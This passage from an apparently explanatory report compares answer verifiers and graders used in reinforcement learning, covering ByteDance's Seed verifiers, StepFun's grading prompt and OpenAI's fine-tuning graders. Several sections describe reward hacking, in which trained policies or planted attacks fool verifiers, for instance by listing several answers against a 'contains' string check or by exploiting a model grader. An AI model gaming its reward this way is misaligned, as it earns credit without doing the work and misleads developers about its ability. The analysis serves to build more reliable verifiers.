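ByteDance gives more detail about its verifiers than the other developers do about theirs. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes two of them. Seed-Verifier reads the question, the reference and the policy's answer, applies human-written principles, and returns YES or NO. Seed-Thinking-Verifier writes a detailed comparison before giving its verdict. ByteDance trained it with reinforcement learning alongside ordinary mathematics problems, checking its verdicts as it would check answers to those problems.

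| Verifier | Accuracy on its training examples | Accuracy on 456 hard cases | Errors on the hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | Over 98% | 82.7% | 79 |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Over 99% | 99.3% | 3 |

People labelled the 456 hard cases, which is better than relying on another model's verdicts. But ByteDance chose cases that Seed-Verifier couldn't handle stably, which was bound to make that verifier look worse. Its 82.7% score therefore isn't an estimate of its accuracy in training, and the 16.6-point gap is weak evidence of how much the reasoning version would improve rewards on ordinary answers. The training-set figures are biased upward because each verifier had already learned from those examples. ByteDance also doesn't report false positives and false negatives separately.

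Seed-Verifier's inconsistent verdicts could do more damage than its error rate suggests. In one of ByteDance's examples, Seed-Verifier compared $2^{19}$ with 524288, which are equal, and accepted the match on some attempts but rejected it on others. Suppose four responses all end in 524288 and the verifier accepts two. GRPO would then reinforce two responses and penalize the other two for the same answer. ByteDance discards questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong, but this filter wouldn't help because the mixed verdicts would keep the question in the batch. With a consistent verifier, the question would count as solved and be discarded.

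ByteDance also says that written reasoning makes a verifier harder to hack. Huang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion after policies and planted attacks fooled their reasoning verifier. ByteDance gives no measurements of hacking, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Capability may explain it, since Huang and colleagues' verifier had only 1.5 billion parameters and learned by imitating judgements. A stronger model trained on whether its verdicts are right may be less likely to repeat a claim of correctness in the answer.

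The reasoning verifier uses a lot of processor time, which ByteDance considers justified by the accurate rewards. But ByteDance reports that Seed-Verifier, which uses less processor time, judged science and mathematics answers during training, so it isn't clear how much of the final run used the more accurate verifier.

ByteDance put as much care into the questions as into the verifier. It started with several hundred thousand competition problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, more than 80% of them mathematics, and ended with 100,000. Its main steps were these:

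- It removed unclear questions and those that an earlier model answered correctly every time.
- It had strong reasoning models answer the remaining questions. If their answers agreed with one another but not with the reference, or took very little reasoning, the reference was suspect and human experts checked it.
- It turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones to prevent guessing.
- It changed some mathematics problems so that the answers would be integers.

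The last step makes answers easier to verify, much as it did for the rules in *DAPO*. A team that adopts only ByteDance's verifier and uses it on questions taken straight from the web shouldn't expect the same reliability.

ByteDance's model scored 77.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The company attributes the improvement mostly to mathematical training that carried over to science, not to additional science data. A good science score is therefore poor evidence that a developer has solved how to verify science answers.

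### From Qwen3 to Step 3.5 Flash

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage that covers a broad range of tasks. In this stage, Alibaba used a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score responses against reference answers. Alibaba says this avoids false negatives and doesn't require a strict format. It also used rules for tasks such as following instructions, and a preference model for questions without a reference answer.

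Su and colleagues had compared the same 72-billion-parameter model's judgments with people's on exam questions and found 93% agreement. This is the closest thing to an outside estimate of its accuracy, although Alibaba used a different prompt and different questions.

By February 2026, StepFun, another Chinese developer, was using a model to verify answers to its core reasoning questions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a policy with 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token. StepFun uses rules to check logic puzzles, instruction following and code. For science, engineering and mathematics, it uses OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, prompting it without further training. Moonshot and ByteDance had built their own verifiers a year earlier, but a developer can now download one that agreed with people on 95% of difficult mathematical answers in the test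 by Aggarwal and colleagues.

StepFun's grading prompt asks for more than a match with the reference:

1. Reject a response that is incomplete, repetitive or without a clear final answer.
2. Compare the final answer with the reference, allowing for rounding.
3. Check every step of the solution, and reject the response if a step is wrong or contradictory.
4. Reject an answer that lacks a format the question requires, such as units.
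5. If the question has several parts, require all of them to be right.
6. In any other case, judge whether the student "truly knows how to solve the problem".

The third step changes what counts as correct. It stops the policy from earning a reward with a lucky guess, but it also gives up much of the advantage of having a reference, because a correct answer gets no reward if the verifier misreads a valid but unusual step. The 95% agreement comes from comparing final answers only, and StepFun publishes the prompt but reports no accuracy figure for it.

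StepFun makes one exception to the first rule. If a response is cut off at the length limit, the training program replaces the zero with an estimate of the reward the policy would have earned. Otherwise, training would punish long reasoning as if it were wrong. The company reports that this kept training stable even when 20% of responses were cut off.

The subjects of the training questions have changed less than the verifiers. StepFun removed questions without a unique final answer and restricted its science data to unambiguous questions. Neither StepFun nor ByteDance describes its verified data as including medicine or economics.

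StepFun is unusual in reporting a comparison with rules. Over 450 training steps on an internal model, the model-based verifier beat plain Math-Verify by an average of 2.0%. This is close to the 2.3 points that Huang and colleagues found in mathematics, but StepFun doesn't name the tests behind the average or say how many runs it made. The number of runs matters because ByteDance reports that two runs can differ by as much as 10 points, especially when a model starts reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. It is also unclear from the average whether the gain came from more lenient matching, the check on reasoning, or both.

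The effect of the verifier may also depend on the kind of question. Aggarwal and colleagues trained policies with both types of verifier and found that a strong model-based one mattered much more when the answers were hard to verify. The choice mattered less on DeepScaleR, where many answers are numbers.

StepFun also reports that reinforcement learning raised its model's score by 3.4% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. This result has a similar weakness to Su and colleagues' ExamQA scores, because GPT-OSS-120B both graded the test and supplied the rewards for science questions in training.

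StepFun reports no reward hacking of its science verifier. Its explicit safeguards are for the preference model, which compares pairs of responses on tasks without a right answer. A second model lowers the preference model's training reward when it reaches the right preference through faulty logic, and this improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3% over 200 steps. StepFun also gives no reward to responses with invented citations or overconfident claims.

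### Graders for paying customers

Reinforcement fine-tuning lets a customer train a company's model on the customer's own tasks. The customer supplies the questions and defines the reward, usually by choosing or writing a grader. OpenAI's *Graders* documents several types, which carry different risks:

| Grader | How it scores an answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| String check | 1 if the answer equals or, if the customer prefers, contains the reference | A policy can list several answers when containing the reference is enough |
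| Text similarity | By how closely the wording matches | A wrong answer can share most of its words with the reference |
| Model grader | With a number from a language model | The policy can learn to exploit the model |
| Python code | With any program the customer writes | A crash counts as a score of 0 |

Customers can also use a formula to combine graders. The Python environment includes SymPy for algebra and RDKit for chemistry, so a customer could compare SMILES strings in code and use the language model only for answers in words.

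OpenAI's sample code uses text similarity to compare "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" with the reference "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair", and the score works out to about 0.76. The example only demonstrates the software, but a real grader of this kind would give an answer with the wrong facts about three quarters of the reward.

The system inserts the policy's output and any stored fields, such as the reference answer, into the model grader's prompt. The grader is meant to return a number within a range that the customer sets. The system clips numbers outside that range and turns anything that isn't a number into 0. In OpenAI's example, the grader gives 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this rule would give an answer of "0.5" half marks when the reference is "1/2". The example prompt also leaves out the question, as HuatuoGPT-o1's did.

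The grader returns a list of reasoning steps along with its score so that it can reason about the answer, but the documented format puts the score first. If the model writes its output in that order, the steps come too late to affect the score, although a reasoning model may have worked through the case beforehand.

OpenAI warns customers about "grader hacking" and suggests comparing the model grader's scores with those of human experts. If the grader's scores are high and the experts' are low, the policy has probably found a weakness in the grader. It also advises testing the grader on expert-ranked answers before training begins. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* adds two conditions for the task: the model must already succeed some of the time, and a lucky guess must not earn a high reward. Economics questions about the direction of an effect would often fail the second condition.

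OpenAI and StepFun give opposite advice on soft rewards. OpenAI recommends a smooth score over pass or fail because a score that changes gradually helps the model learn what matters. StepFun tried three levels for grading research reports and found that the middle one, "partially satisfied", often didn't match experts' preferences. It converted the levels to a binary reward and reports faster progress. Neither company publishes figures for its claim. A smooth score is useful only if the grader can distinguish a somewhat better answer from a somewhat worse one, so a customer should test that before choosing.

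Other companies have sold similar services. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* lists o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, as generally available for this training and GPT-5 as a private preview. The service requires a grader. Seekr's *grpo fine tuning* offers a language-model grader as one component of a reward. These pages show that graders were on sale, but not how many customers used them or whether the customers' models improved.

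OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Before then, five of the nine models that OpenAI lists as model graders are due to shut down by December 11, 2026, including all four that reason before answering. The closure affects customers' training and doesn't show which verifiers OpenAI uses for its own models.
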